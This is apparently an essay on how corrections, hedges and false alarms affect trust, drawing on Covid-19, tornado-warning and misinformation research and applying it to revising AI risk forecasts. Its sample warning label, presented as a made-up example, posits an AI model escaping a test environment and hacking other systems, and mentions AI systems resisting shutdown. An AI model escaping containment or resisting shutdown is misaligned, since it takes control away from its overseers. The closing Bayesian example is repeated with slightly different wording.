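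An early mistake can also make people less receptive to a later, better message. In April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of Covid-19 deaths. Some first read reminders that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Those who did were less likely to revise their own estimates in response to the projection and trusted the government less. They may have been reacting to how wrong Trump's first statements seemed rather than to the change in the government's message.

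In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) better isolated the effect of changes in guidance. They gave 300 Canadians and Americans similar summaries of Covid-19 guidance that stressed either how much it had stayed the same or how much it had changed. For example, one version described officials as having recommended masks months earlier, while the other described them as having advised against masks. People who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

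In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, some people first read a short text explaining that guidance changes because the evidence improves and asking them to imagine being a public health authority. Reminders that guidance had changed lowered people's intentions to protect themselves and their opinion of the authorities, but only among those who had not read this text.

It may matter when people are told that uncertainty is normal. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Spanish experiment on an imaginary flu outbreak in which the health ministry admitted uncertainty and added, in the same message, that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. People still trusted the ministry less than when it sounded certain.

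Stating a specific doubt at the start can also reduce the later loss of trust. In an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, summarised by Gretton and Mastroianni, people learned that a Covid-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had suggested. Their trust in the representative fell less if the original message had admitted uncertainty. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, found a similar effect when results were worse than expected but still within the range people had seen. This is a reason not to narrow a range to look more confident, because stating a range may not protect trust if the result falls outside it.

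The same pattern appears with automated advisers. In a small experiment in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people initially trusted an artificial teammate equally whether or not it gave a measure of uncertainty with its advice. After it made a mistake, they trusted it more if it had given one.

*National health governance, science and the media* argues that German politicians could change their Covid-19 messages more easily because they had repeatedly admitted how little they knew. Between the first two waves, confidence in the government fell by 0.36 points in Germany and 0.73 in Britain, where politicians had claimed to be following the science. But it fell by only 0.14 in Sweden, where officials had made much the same claim. The three countries also had different policies and death rates, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of admitting doubt.

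Scientists who correct themselves may lose less respect than they fear. In a 2016 survey of 4,786 American adults, Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek found that scientists' reputations depended more on how they worked and responded to a failed replication than on whether their first result was true. The scientists were hypothetical, though, and no one had changed careers or voted for a law because of their results.

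### False alarms

A good alarm will often go off when there is no danger, because missing a real danger would be much worse than giving a needless warning. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body often produces anxiety, pain or vomiting when nothing serious is wrong.

People may stop responding to warnings after frequent false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Operators who experience false alarms at work can respond more slowly and less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The evidence on drivers is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false collision warnings made drivers comply less and others in which the warnings made little difference.

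About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they can be used to test how false alarms affect people's responses. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

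But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter. Deaths are a better measure than people's recollections of what they did, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths. The cry-wolf effect probably exists, but frequent false alarms clearly don't make everyone ignore warnings.

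*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people lose confidence mainly when volcano alerts sound like yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. People later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a volcano on Guadeloupe, to be justified even though no major eruption followed. Failures to warn before eruptions in Japan in 2014 and New Zealand in 2019, however, drew lasting criticism.

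### Corrected claims that linger

Even a clear correction may not fully undo a first impression. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report attributes the fire to carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says the liquids did not cause it. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. People who read the correction rely on the false claim less than those who saw no correction, but often more than those who never saw the claim.

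This can happen even when people remember the correction, or when researchers have warned them about the effect beforehand, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* points out. One explanation is that once readers learn the liquids didn't start the fire, they no longer know what did, and they may prefer a wrong explanation to having none.

Corrections seem to work best when they replace the retracted cause with another, such as evidence of arson. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that this makes corrections more effective, though it rarely removes the misinformation's influence altogether. The format of the correction seems to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compared stating the myth first, the fact first and only the fact, across four experiments. In a 2020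 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim and without a long delay. People who have published a mistaken warning are therefore in a good position to correct it, if they do so quickly.

Alarming claims may influence people more than positive ones even after they are corrected. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections removed the effect of positive false claims on people's attitudes but only part of the effect of negative ones. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative claims had changed attitudes more to begin with.

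If a scenario says that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and that doesn't happen, announcing only a later date would leave the original story in readers' minds. The scenario's writers would probably do better to explain what slowed things down, for instance that AI wrote the code but people still had to choose the experiments. The *AI 2027* team gave a reason of this kind when it moved its dates. Readers may accept a revised probability more easily than the warehouse correction, because the cause of the danger stays the same and only its likelihood changes.

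### What a provisional label should contain

A useful label would show which claims are firm, which are guesses, what evidence would change them, and which version the reader has. The table lists the closest test of each part.

| Part of the label | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is firm | No direct test seems to exist | Unknown |
| What is a guess, and how wrong it could be | Ranges and vague hedges around statistics | A range costs little trust, but a vague hedge costs more |
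| What would change it | An advance explanation of why guidance changes | It prevented the harm from reminders of past changes |
| Which version this is | A note that an estimate of British GDP was likely to be revised | No effect on trust in the source |

The last two tests are only approximate. The explanation of changing guidance did not name evidence that would change any particular claim. The note on GDP, which Kerr and colleagues cite, said the estimate was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" but gave no version number or date for the next estimate.

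A team publishing an early warning about AI might write:

> This is version 1, dated December 2026. We are confident that an AI model escaped from a test environment this summer and hacked other systems. We guess that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2040, though better evidence could move that to 3% or 25%. We would lower it if developers could show that much more capable systems do not resist being switched off. We expect to publish version 2 in March, with a list of changes and the reasons for them.

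The probabilities are invented. The range is in the same sentence as the guess so that reporters quote both. The list of changes matters because, according to *Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, health authorities and governments didn't always explain why their Covid-19 advice had changed, and people sometimes experienced this as untruthful. The word "preliminary" alone would be shorter, but readers might overlook it as they overlooked "estimated".

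A label such as "version 1" can't make a warning tentative if the text itself is a confident, frightening story, because readers may remember the story and forget the label. Green and Brock found that calling a story fiction made almost no difference to how much it affected beliefs, and there is little reason to expect "version 1" to have more effect.

### From tornadoes to extinction

Experiments on how people read numbers probably apply to warnings of catastrophe better than research on false alarms does, because readers have to understand a range whether it describes unemployment or extinction. But a statistician's range comes from data and a known method, while a range for extinction is mostly somebody's judgement. Readers who realise this may trust the extinction range less.

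People find out within an hour or so whether a tornado has hit their town, and after enough warnings they can judge the forecaster. Nobody would survive to see an extinction warning confirmed, so people can only ever see such warnings fail to come true. A warning that leads governments to prevent the catastrophe will also look like a false alarm.

Quiet years are still weak evidence against a modest probability. Suppose people think a forecaster is equally likely to be right or a needless alarmist. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and if the forecaster is an alarmist, the real chance is 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the forecaster was right is

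0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a skeptic gives 0.1%, an observer might start out thinking each is equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the probability that the forecaster was right falls only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it would have fallen to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9%. The public may not make this distinction, especially if headlines have turned "10%" into "AI will kill us by 2030". A forecaster who gave a modest probability could then lose as much credibility as one who had been nearly certain.

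Most of these experiments involve a single statement and at most one change, but people who forecast AI may move their dates earlier or later every few months. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty affects trust. A record of small, explained changes could make a forecaster look careful, or it could make people wait for the next revision before acting.
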